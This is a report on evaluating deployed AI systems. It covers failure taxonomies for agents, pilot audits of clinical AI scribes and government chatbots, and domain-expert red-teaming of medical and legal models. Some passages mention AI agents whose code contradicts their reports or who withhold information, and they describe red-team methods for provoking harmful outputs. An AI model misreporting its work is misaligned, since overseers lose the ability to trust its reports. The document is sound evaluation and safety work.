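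People seem to find it harder to agree on the type of failure than on its consequences. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety test made of recorded agent runs, three people labeled 50 unsafe runs. On average, their labels matched the final audited ones 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk, 84.7% for the harm, and 67.3% for the failure mode. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts sorted the failures of agents doing research. They agreed more readily on failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the report, than on those that require a judgment about the agent's thinking.

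Clearer definitions may help labelers agree. Li and colleagues found agreement of only 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot, mostly because of borderline cases and inconsistent interpretation. When two people later labeled samples independently, kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.79.

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies have a single expert judge outputs, whom they call a "benevolent dictator". One person can decide quickly and doesn't have to negotiate every label. They suggest that if a company needs five experts to judge one interaction, its product may be too broad. They make an exception for large organizations that work across several fields or cultures.

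When only one expert reviews the outputs, nobody can see that expert's mistakes. Working alone, one reviewer in the table above would have reported a failure rate of 30% and the other 25%, and neither would have seen any sign of a problem. Even matching scores can hide a disagreement. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* sometimes gave an answer the same score for different reasons.

A sensible compromise is for one expert to be responsible for the definitions while a second person independently labels a share of the same outputs. The two then discuss their disagreements. For each one, Husain and Shankar recommend asking which part of the rubric caused it, adding a rule or an example to settle it, and relabeling the affected outputs. If the reviewers still disagree, the expert decides and writes down the reason. In a hospital, some disagreements will remain because two competent consultants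 would treat the same patient differently. The inventory should list those as open questions about the standard, since they may not be model errors.

### Borrowing a taxonomy

An organization can also start from existing categories. One prominent set is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which covers applications in which several model-driven agents divide up a task. A group led from the University of California, Berkeley built it for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by closely analyzing 150 traces with human experts. The paper's dataset has more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven software frameworks.

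MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. System design failures include disobeying the task specification, repeating steps and losing the conversation history. Misalignment between agents includes withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Verification failures include stopping too early and checking the result badly or not at all. Expert reviewers applying the taxonomy agreed with a kappa of 0.88. Li and colleagues reported a lower kappa for their own scheme, but it has 65 types, which give reviewers many more chances to disagree.

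High agreement shows that people can apply the categories consistently to traces like those used to develop them, but not that the categories suit another organization's work. Several groups have tested MAST on new material.

Li and colleagues collected 1,196 failures of agent software from fault reports on GitHub and judged that 63% belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. The exact share is uncertain. When they inspected 50 failures one by one, MAST could not describe 39 of them, compared with 33 under their mapping of types, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 (a kappa of about 0.32). GitHub reports also include many faults in tools and infrastructure, which MAST was not meant to cover. Still, both methods placed well over half of the failures outside MAST.

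Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that work for different parties, such as a buyer and a seller. From more than 2,500 runs they derived 20 failure modes by open coding to saturation. Seven of these had no counterpart in MAST. In one, an agent reports that a document was "not provided" when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. Three of MAST's modes, including the loss of conversation history, never arose because each agent kept its own records.

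*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), written by some of MAST's creators, argues that a fixed list will always miss failures specific to a role or a field. When a model built taxonomies for six fields, any two had on average only 14% of their combined categories in common. MAST still worked almost as well as a custom taxonomy on one set of programming problems, where an agent solved 70% with feedback in the terms of its own taxonomy, 68% with MAST and 60% with free-form comments. For that agent, having some stable list of failures seems to have helped more than having a custom one.

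MAST would be a poor fit for the insurer, whose letter-drafting assistant doesn't have multiple agents that could fail to coordinate. All five notes in the example would probably be classified as missing or incomplete verification. That would merge the two categories the expert had just separated, and it wouldn't show that the software ignores amendments. A borrowed list is more useful after the expert has read the first 30 traces, when it can suggest failures to look for that the pool happened not to contain, without shaping the expert's first impressions.

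### Deciding which failures come first

Engineers in aviation, car making and medicine have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military set out in 1949, to rank possible faults. In its classic form, a team scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection. A higher detection score means the fault is harder to catch, and a 10 means that existing checks will almost certainly miss it. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

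Including detection improves on a list ordered by frequency, because an error that the claims handler always catches does little damage. But multiplying the three scores is a flaw, because it can rank a serious error equal to a trivial one. Suppose the insurer gives a wrong deadline, which can make a customer lose the right to appeal, a 9 for severity, a 2 for occurrence and a 4 for detection. It gives a wrong title, such as "Mr." instead of "Dr.", a 3, a 6 and a 4. Both errors then score 72.

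The scores are ranks, but multiplying them treats them as quantities. A severity of 9 is worse than a 3, but not necessarily three times as bad. With 8,000 refusal letters a month, the insurer would have about 120 wrong deadlines and 720 wrong titles. If a wrong deadline cost customers $300 on average and a wrong title $1, the monthly harm before any checking would be $36,000 from deadlines and $720 from titles. The real costs are hard to know, but almost any serious guess would show different amounts of harm from the two failures, even though their scores multiply to the same number.

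In 2019 the joint handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the risk priority number with a table that gives severity the most weight. Husain and Shankar give similar advice for AI applications. They distrust complicated weighted scores and suggest separating the failures that should block a release from those the organization can tolerate. An insurer could sort its failure modes by severity, then by estimated rate within each level.

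The detection score is often the least reliable of the three because teams tend to guess it. A team that assumed doctors catch most errors in AI drafts, for example, would have been wrong about the physicians in the PcMED Project's study. The insurer can get a better figure by slipping letters with known errors into the handlers' queue, counting how many come back corrected, and removing the rest before they reach the post room.

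## Pilot audits

Reading a hundred traces can show the insurer which errors to look for, but not how often each will occur once its claims department relies on the software. The insurer can estimate those rates beforehand with a pilot audit of a limited release or a limited set of cases.

### What to settle before the pilot

The insurer has to decide which claims handlers will use the assistant. Volunteers are easier to recruit, but they are often keener and better with software than the colleagues who will get the assistant later. The insurer also has to choose which letters to check. A random selection is best, because handlers who pick their own may skip the awkward ones. The checker could be the handler who signed the letter or a colleague seeing it for the first time. Either one needs something to check the letter against, such as the policy and the claim file.

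The easiest decision for organizations to put off is what result would stop the release. Suppose the pilot finds wrong deadlines in 1.5% of letters. A manager who has spent six months on the project may focus on the 98.5% that are right, while a claims lawyer focuses on the 120 customers a month who get the wrong date. They will find it easier to agree on a limit before they know the result. The sample also has to be big enough to test the limit. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of letters have a wrong deadline, the insurer would need to check about 300 randomly chosen letters and find no wrong deadlines.

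### Replay, silent running and live use

In a replay, the organization runs the application on finished cases and compares the outputs with what is known about them. The insurer could feed in last year's refused claims and compare the drafts with the letters its handlers sent. No customer sees the drafts, and the insurer can rerun the same claims after every change to the prompt. But the old letters may contain mistakes too, so a reviewer has to judge each difference.

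*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. The researchers played each scribe four recorded consultations with simulated patients, three times each. The recordings came from the website of a Canadian certification exam for family doctors, along with exact transcripts and notes written by physicians. The researchers also added typing, office chatter and interruptions. All six scribes wrote good to excellent notes, but none was consistently free of errors. Some wrote an excellent note from a flawed transcript, and some did the reverse, so a clinic that checked only the transcripts would have misjudged the notes. Four exam cases are enough to compare products on equal terms, but they are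 unlikely to represent the mix of patients in a particular clinic.

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the application processes live cases while staff work as usual without seeing its outputs. The inputs are as messy as they will be after release, and a bad output can't hurt anyone. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an example at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. During a trial in 2025, half of the clinicians saw the signals. For the other half, the software logged the signals without showing them.

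Silent running cannot show how people will respond. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as clinicians who couldn't. Penda's staff sat with clinicians at every clinic and found that the signals often arrived too late to be useful because the software slowed down when many people used it at once, a problem earlier testing had not revealed. After engineers fixed the delay and managers began coaching, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

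Problems like these appear only in live use, the only one of the three designs in which an error can reach a customer or patient.

### The scribe pilot at UC Davis

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians reviewed 356 of their own drafts (4.7%) with a short online form that asked about four types of error. An accidental inclusion is something said during the visit that the scribe wrongly put in the note or attributed to the wrong person. An accidental omission is something the scribe left out that the physician would have included if writing the note unaided. A hallucination is something in the note that nobody discussed. Bias means including or omitting information in a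 way that could lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable or legally protected group.

The physician rated each type of error in a note by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). The physician gave a 2 when a draft recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, a 4 when a draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and a 5 when a draft left out a CT scan the clinician had discussed.

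| Error type | Notes affected | Rated 1 to 3 | Rated 4 or 5 | Share rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | 64 (18.0%) | 57 | 7 | 11% |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 32 | 9 | 22% |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 28 | 5 | 15% |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 2 | 50% |

About a third of the notes (114) had at least one of these errors, and 19 (5.3%) had one rated 4 or 5. The true number with errors is probably a little higher, because the published counts group notes whose errors were rated 0 with notes that had no errors. As in Asgari and colleagues' experiments, omissions were more common and hallucinations were more often serious.

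Taylor and colleagues also combined the ratings into a quality score from 0 to 4, and the median note scored 4. This score is a poor guide to safety because a note loses only 0.2 points per severity point. A single error that threatens serious and imminent harm leaves a note with a score of 3, while a note with all four types of error, each rated 2, would score lower, at 2.4. Only 11 notes scored below 3, although 19 contained a serious error.

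If the 356 notes were typical, the scribe drafted about 400 notes with a serious error in two months, though sampling error alone would allow a range of about 260 to 620. But the notes were not a random sample. Each physician was supposed to assess ten notes on each of two days, which would have produced 620 assessments in all, but most did fewer despite repeated reminders. The median was 11 per physician, and the only endocrinologist assessed none. The missing notes could bias the result in either direction. Physicians may have skipped the form on busy days, when conversations were more hurried and drafts perhaps worse, or they may have been more likely to fill it in when a draft annoyed them.

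The physicians had also volunteered as early adopters. Taylor and colleagues do not name an error rate that would have stopped the release. They conclude that the notes were generally of high quality and that careful review by clinicians remains imperative. A hospital that allowed serious errors in at most 2% of drafts would have judged the same 5.3% a failure.

### What the treating physician can miss

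The treating physician is in some ways the best judge of a note, because they were in the room and know what the patient meant. An outsider with a transcript can't tell when the note leaves out something the physician saw but never said aloud.

But the physicians at Davis checked the drafts against their memory, not a recording. Half of the reviews began more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter began more than 21 hours after it. Memory is least useful for catching omissions, because a physician who has forgotten that the patient mentioned losing weight won't notice that the note leaves it out. Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form, which made the pilot practical but suggests they didn't think about their answers for long.

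In the PcMED Project's study, physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous draft replies to patients. If the physicians at Davis had missed the same share, about 16% of the drafts would have contained a serious error instead of 5.3%. Nobody measured how many they missed, but they probably did better than that, because they knew the patients and the form asked them to look for errors.

The scribe's vendor also supplied the share of words that physicians changed before signing. The median was 9% across the 960 notes with data, and physicians left 143 of those notes unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A low figure can mean that the drafts were good or that the physician barely read them. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they assessed, but they changed a median of 34% of the words in the 21 of their notes with editing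 data. They may have been fixing the style or correcting errors that they didn't report on the form. Having a colleague check 50 of the drafts against recordings could have settled this, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that future studies compare notes with transcripts.

A larger pilot at Hawaii Pacific Health also relied on self-review. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, followed 79 clinicians who produced more than 25,600 notes between December 2024 and February 2025. The clinicians rated 494 of the notes (about 2%) for accuracy, thoroughness and tone, on scales from 1 to 5. For accuracy, 86.6% of the rated notes got a 4 or 5 and 4.7% got a 1 or 2.

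These ratings are of little use for an error inventory. The accuracy question mentioned hallucinations and the thoroughness question mentioned critical omissions, but a 3 for accuracy could mean one invented diagnosis or several misspelled drugs, so a hospital couldn't tell from the scores what to warn its doctors about. It also couldn't compare the 4.7% with the 5.3% at Davis, because the 4.7% is the share of notes with low marks and the 5.3% is the share with a dangerous error.

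The Hawaii study offers a rare check on self-reports, though about time rather than errors. Before the pilot, 25 of the 79 clinicians said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards only six said so. In computer logs, the most frequent users' after-hours work fell by less than four minutes a day, which could be due to chance. The two measures cover different groups and define after-hours work differently, but the gap is large. People who like a tool may overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

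### Errors per sentence and errors per note

The 11.5% of notes with a hallucination at Davis looks far worse than the 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues reported. But the second figure is a share of sentences. They found 191 hallucinated sentences among 12,999 in 450 notes, and an average note had about 29 sentences. If hallucinations struck sentences independently, the chance that a note of 30 sentences contained at least one would be

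1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

So the same data could support both "1.5% of sentences are wrong" and "about 36% of notes contain a made-up statement". A supplier will probably prefer the first, but the second is closer to what a doctor needs to know, because doctors sign whole notes.

The 36% estimate is somewhat too high because it assumes errors are independent, when in fact they cluster. One of the 18 versions of the application, which extracted facts from the transcript before writing, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in only 25 notes. Allowing for that version alone lowers the estimate to about 31%. The remaining errors probably cluster too, since a confusing consultation can cause several errors. Anyone with the labeled notes can get the exact figure by counting how many contain an error.

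The choice of unit matters even more for omissions, which Asgari and colleagues counted as a share of the sentences in the transcript.

| Unit | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 1.47% of the note | 3.45% of the transcript |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Average per note, major only | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| In a day of 20 visits, major only | about 4 | about 13 |

The averages include some bad versions that no clinic would use. They should also be compared with notes written by people, which had about one error and four omissions on average in an earlier study that Asgari and colleagues cite.

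Even in the same unit, the Davis figure isn't comparable with the one from Asgari and colleagues. If Davis notes also had 30 sentences and each affected note had one hallucinated sentence, about 0.4% of sentences would be hallucinated, roughly a quarter of the rate that Asgari and colleagues found. The Davis scribe may have been better, but a weaker check may explain some or all of the difference. In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript of a mock consultation, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. That procedure would probably catch more errors than the Davis check, which relied on one physician's memory.

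The best versions in those experiments may also be less safe than they look. One had no major omissions in 25 notes, but that result is still possible with a true rate as high as 11% of notes. The team, most of whom worked for a scribe company called Tortus, also scored its prompts on the same 25 transcripts it had used to improve them. A clinic would need to test the best version on new consultations.

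### A failure that the pilot's patients can hide

A pilot can find only the failures that its cases can trigger. Many patients in the United States speak to their doctor through an interpreter, and interpreters make mistakes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested how AI scribes handle these mistakes. They wrote five scenes in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreting errors. Three medical students acted out the scenes, and the researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes.

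One scribe carried 11 of the 20 interpreter errors (55%) into its notes and the other carried 12 (60%), a difference too small to be meaningful with so few errors. The results differed more by speaker. The first scribe carried over eight of the ten errors that misreported the patient but three of the ten that misreported the clinician, and the second carried over ten and two. In one scene, a parent says in Spanish that a child coughs at night and wheezes, and the interpreter leaves out the wheezing. One scribe recovered it from the Spanish, and the other left it out.

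A clinic with only English-speaking patients would never see this failure. Self-review might not reveal it either, because a physician who speaks no Spanish heard the same wrong English as the scribe. The scribes may be no worse than the physician's own notes on this point, since without AI such a physician would presumably have written down all ten of the patient's misreported statements.

Some of the scribes' errors are harder to excuse. After the interpreter left out a patient's remark about not hearing well, one scribe wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems". In another scene, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that the patient denied having black stools, a mistake a physician might easily make too.

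A correct note can also hide a mistake in what the patient was told. One clinician recommended Tylenol every six hours, and the interpreter said every four. Both scribes wrote six, which the researchers counted as an error avoided, but nothing in the record would show that the patient went home with the wrong instruction.

The study used actors, scripted errors and the versions of the scribes available in August 2025, so its percentages don't predict how many real notes are wrong. A clinic that uses interpreters could include interpreted visits in its pilot and have a bilingual colleague check the notes against the recordings.

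### Comparing staff with and without the tool

The Davis and Hawaii pilots counted errors in drafts. Penda wanted to know whether its clinicians made fewer mistakes with AI Consult than without it, so it needed a comparison group.

Before the trial, Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool. One case had too little documentation to score, and the team found no harmful advice in the other 99. That result is compatible with a true rate of harmful advice of up to 3%, or 12,000 visits a year if the tool ran in all 400,000 of Penda's annual visits. Clinicians had to ask the earlier version for advice, while the new one runs automatically and interrupts them. Penda tested the new version before release, but the 100-case audit covered only the earlier one.

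Penda then gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The main trial ran from March 1 to April 18, 2025, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool or that the study was about AI. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

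In absolute terms, the published results imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and about 49% of visits with it. The raters may have applied a strict standard, and they often disagreed. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was not far above chance (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). This disagreement makes the 57% unreliable, but it affects the comparison less, because the same raters judged both groups without knowing which visits had used the tool, and random rating mistakes tend to shrink a real difference rather than create one.

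A bigger doubt is that the raters saw only the written record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill in missing information, so some of the improvement could be in the records rather than in the care. This seems most likely for history-taking and examination, where errors fell the most, by 32%. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

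OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors work there. The random assignment and blind ratings leave less room for bias than a survey of satisfied users would, but an independent replication would still be useful.

Korom and colleagues compared the tool's final signal with the physicians' ratings, a less prominent result that may be the most useful for an error inventory. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended on red and 34% of those that ended on green, so errors were more likely after red but still common after green. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the color. Penda could tell its clinicians to take red treatment alerts seriously but not to rely on the signal when ordering tests.

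### Public services

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services using guidance from the official website. The Government Digital Service built it on Anthropic's Claude models and released it in stages. According to the agency's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the first three phases were internal and the fourth had a dozen users. The team then invited 1,000 users.

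Two public pilots followed. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version, and staff scored 1,084 of the answers. In a later test in the government's phone app, 641 people asked 2,670 questions, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338. The rules for the app test limited potential harm by capping participation at 2,000 people and ending their access after four weeks, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a record published by DSIT, the responsible ministry.

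The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the team read conversation logs between pilots to find out what was going wrong. Some people using the web version got no answer because their questions were ambiguous, so the team had the chatbot ask them what they meant. The paper also lists six criteria for judging changes, including accuracy, completeness and consistency. Each new version had to improve on at least one without getting worse on the others.

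Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest, and the chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% refers to the answers it gives, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. The standard is strict, and a partial answer often counts as inaccurate. But the Government Digital Service doesn't divide the errors by severity, so a missing detail about renewing a passport may count the same as a wrong income limit for a benefit. It also doesn't say how much of the grading behind the 90% was done by experts and how much by automated tools.

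The chatbot became available to all users of the app on March 26, 2026, without publicity, and officially launched on May 14. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports the same level of performance as in the pilot. At that level, about 1,300 answers would have been inaccurate if every question was within scope.

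An average across all topics can hide poor results on one of them. Tax is among the subjects people ask about most, and tax specialists soon found problems. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) relays a report in *The Times* that the chatbot gave tax expert Dan Neidle misleading answers about capital gains tax and the income limits for tax-free childcare. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which helps people who can't afford a tax adviser, ran its own test and reports in *New GOV.UK chatbot* that accuracy on tax questions seemed to be below 90%, though its sample was much smaller.

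One of its examples concerns a charge that recovers winter fuel payments from people with incomes above £35,000. The first line of the chatbot's answer could convince readers that they didn't owe the charge, even if other income took them over the limit. The answer later told them to check their total income. A grader who read the whole answer might pass it, even though it would mislead a pensioner who stopped after the first line. The pilot could have caught more errors like this by drawing a separate sample for each major topic and having a tax specialist grade the tax answers.

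Britain's Home Office used a stricter check for the tool that summarizes asylum interviews, described in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). According to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, specialists reviewed every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without AI.

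This protected the applicants, and it gave the Home Office an error rate based on every summary in the pilot. But caseworkers never received the summaries that the specialists rejected, so the pilot couldn't show whether they would have noticed the errors themselves. That became important in April 2026, when all asylum caseworkers got the tool. In *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, the Open Rights Group found that experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that the error rate in those checks was higher than in the pilot. The group campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, but it based its findings on ministers' answers and freedom-of-information requests. The live cases may have been harder or the checkers stricter. Either way, caseworkers now receive faulty summaries that specialists would have removed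 during the pilot.

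## Red-teaming by domain experts

The tax specialists who found misleading answers in GOV.UK Chat soon after its launch presumably knew which rules were easy to get wrong. Expert red-teaming brings such people in before release to write and run cases on which they expect the application to fail. Somebody else then grades the outputs. The name comes from cybersecurity, where a "red team" plays the attacker.

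Some red teams imitate malicious users who try to get around a model's safeguards. A hospital or an insurer mostly needs to test the model on difficult requests that an honest employee might send during ordinary work.

### How an exercise runs

*The PIEE Cycle* (Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a four-phase framework for hospitals: planning, gathering information and writing prompts, running the prompts, and evaluating the results. The researchers developed it at the Mayo Clinic and had no validation results when they published it, so it is better treated as a sensible checklist than as a proven method. For the planning phase, they recommend choosing a narrow problem. A pediatric emergency department, for example, might test only how a model prioritizes infants with a fever.

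The next step is to recruit people with different roles. At the insurer, a claims handler knows which files are messy, an appeals lawyer knows which mistakes lose cases, and an engineer knows which documents the software can access. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at Stanford University with 80 participants, including clinicians, students and engineers. Each team had at least one physician and one computing expert. The medical participants contributed clinical scenarios, some ethically difficult, and the technical participants knew how the wording of a request could change the response.

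The best prompts come from cases somebody remembers, with the names removed and details changed. The Stanford organizers supplied invented patient notes with the clutter and abbreviations of real ones, so teams could ask complicated questions without writing a new record each time. They told participants to write hard prompts but leave out commands nobody would give in real medical care.

Experts should record the expected answer to each case they write before running it. In one example from Trabilsy and colleagues, a patient with badly controlled diabetes is waiting for elective nose surgery. The senior physician has cleared the operation, but the correct advice is to postpone it. The model replied that better blood sugar control would be ideal but that the physician could make the final decision. Without an expected answer, a grader might pass this response because it mentions the diabetes.

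A second group should grade the responses, since people who have spent a day looking for failures may see them too easily. At Stanford, the teams graded the responses first, and six medical students then reviewed them all. Two students reviewed each response, and a third settled disagreements.

Finally, the organization keeps the case as a permanent test. The insurer's record of one might look like this.

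| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | A customer has a home policy and a separate jewelry policy. Her ring is stolen, and the home policy excludes it. |
| Request | "Draft a letter refusing the claim under the home policy." |
| Expected answer | The letter refuses the claim but tells her that the jewelry policy may cover the ring. |
| Fails if | The letter implies that she has no cover at all. |
| Author and grader | A claims handler; an appeals lawyer |
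| Results | March version: fail. April version: pass. June version: fail. |

### What the Stanford exercise found

The Stanford teams wrote 376 prompts, and the researchers ran each one through four versions of ChatGPT, producing 1,504 responses. A response was "inappropriate" if it could harm a patient, revealed private health information, contained a factual error (which the researchers counted as a hallucination) or showed bias. One response could have several of these problems.

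| Version | Inappropriate | Hallucination | Bias | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97 (25.8%) | 56 | 30 | 27 | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 62 (16.5%) | 27 | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4 with internet access | 67 (17.8%) | 32 | 22 | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 77 (20.5%) | 41 | 29 | 14 | 4 |
| All | 303 (20.1%) | 156 | 101 | 71 | 31 |

The share of inappropriate responses varied less by task than by model. It ranged from 16.1% for treatment plans to 23.9% for checking facts, with differential diagnosis at 18.8%, messages to patients at 20.7%, and summaries and note-writing both at 22.7%.

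These models are several generations old, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between versions is still useful for deciding which tests to keep. GPT-3.5 responded appropriately to 279 of the 376 prompts, and at least one of the three newer versions responded inappropriately to 81 of those 279 (29%). The paper's abstract gives this share as 21.5%, which is 81 divided by all 376 prompts. Some of the 81 may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently at another time, and each prompt had three chances to fail with the newer versions.

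Improvements were about as common. Of the 97 prompts that GPT-3.5 failed, 85 passed on at least one newer version. A hospital that had kept only the 97 failures as its test set would have seen a lot of progress and none of the 81 new problems. Hospitals should also keep the cases that the application passes.

Many of the failures took a long time to verify. In one case, GPT-4 cited three references for its advice on counseling a patient about pain. All three articles existed in the journals it named, but none supported the advice. In another, the model stated that a patient had never been pregnant, although the patient's surgical history listed a "C-Section".

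The exercise also showed that asking a model about a rule isn't enough to tell whether it will follow the rule in a task. When participants asked whether Black patients need a racial correction in estimates of kidney function, the model was likely to warn that this practice is outdated. When they asked it to calculate kidney function with a formula that includes the correction, it was likely to use the formula without a warning. Teams also found bias by sending the same request twice and changing only the patient's race, gender or name. An insurer could do the same with two otherwise identical claims.

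### Wrong answers and wrong sources in legal research

A correct answer can cite an irrelevant source. This is a serious failure for a lawyer, because a court will look up the source. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024; published in a law journal in 2025) graded the correctness of answers separately from the relevance of their sources. The study tested three research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search a legal database and have a model write an answer from the results. The vendors had advertised such tools as avoiding hallucinations.

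The team, which included legal scholars, assembled 202 questions, 162 of which they wrote or adapted themselves. Eighty were general research questions, 70 were about points on which courts differ or the law had changed, 30 were about simple facts, and 22 contained a mistaken premise. The researchers registered the questions before testing the tools, so they could not quietly drop the ones the tools answered well.

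An answer was considered incorrect if it contained any false statement. A correct answer was considered "misgrounded" if a source it cited did not support the claim. For example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, as support. Incorrect and misgrounded answers both counted as hallucinations. Refusals and correct answers without sources counted as incomplete.

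| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often across all the questions, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate was no higher largely because it seldom gave a complete answer. Its complete answers were wrong or misgrounded nearly half the time (last column).

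A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real one to discover that it doesn't support the claim it's cited for. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land as if it were in force, and cited the case in which the state's supreme court had struck the law down.

The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor search results contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. A firm using Lexis+ AI might train its lawyers to look for missing cases, and a firm using Westlaw might train them to check what the cited cases decided. The grading seems fairly reliable. A fourth person, who had seen only the written instructions, relabeled 48 of the answers, and the agreement with the original labels had a kappa of 0.77.

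Evidence on newer legal tools is patchy. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviews the evaluations and finds that they appear slowly, measure different tasks, and each cover particular tools at one moment. The closest successor is Vals AI's *VLAIR*, which tested four products in July 2025 on 200 questions and reference answers from large US law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and a group of lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%, partly because their shorter answers left out elements that the law firms expected.

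Here too, grading sources separately helped. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialized legal products, at 80%, but scored six points lower on the quality of its citations. Most participants also did worse, by 14 points on average, on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

These scores include partial credit, so a score of 78% doesn't mean 22% of the answers were wrong, and the scores can't be compared with Magesh and colleagues' rates. They also can't show whether the tools from 2024 have improved, because the market leaders were absent, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Results may also differ between countries. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), people outperformed every AI model on legal research.

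*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them (42%), somebody had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. Demir also asked models to match citations to their holdings (the points the courts decided). In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, the correct choice was "none of these", but six text-generating models picked a holding anyway in 38% to 86% of those cases. Most were cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may do better. A law firm can run a similar test by including questions for which its database has no good case.

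Citation-checking software does not yet solve the problem. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, using a taxonomy drawn from real filings. The best system they report, built on GPT-5, found 84.4% of the errors. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55%. This implies that about six in ten alarms were false.

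### Letting software write the hard cases

Experts' time is expensive, and their prompts become outdated as models change. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) automated most of the work. They first tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The median model answered 86% of the questions correctly. When they changed the instructions to say that more than one option could be right, the median fell to 80%.

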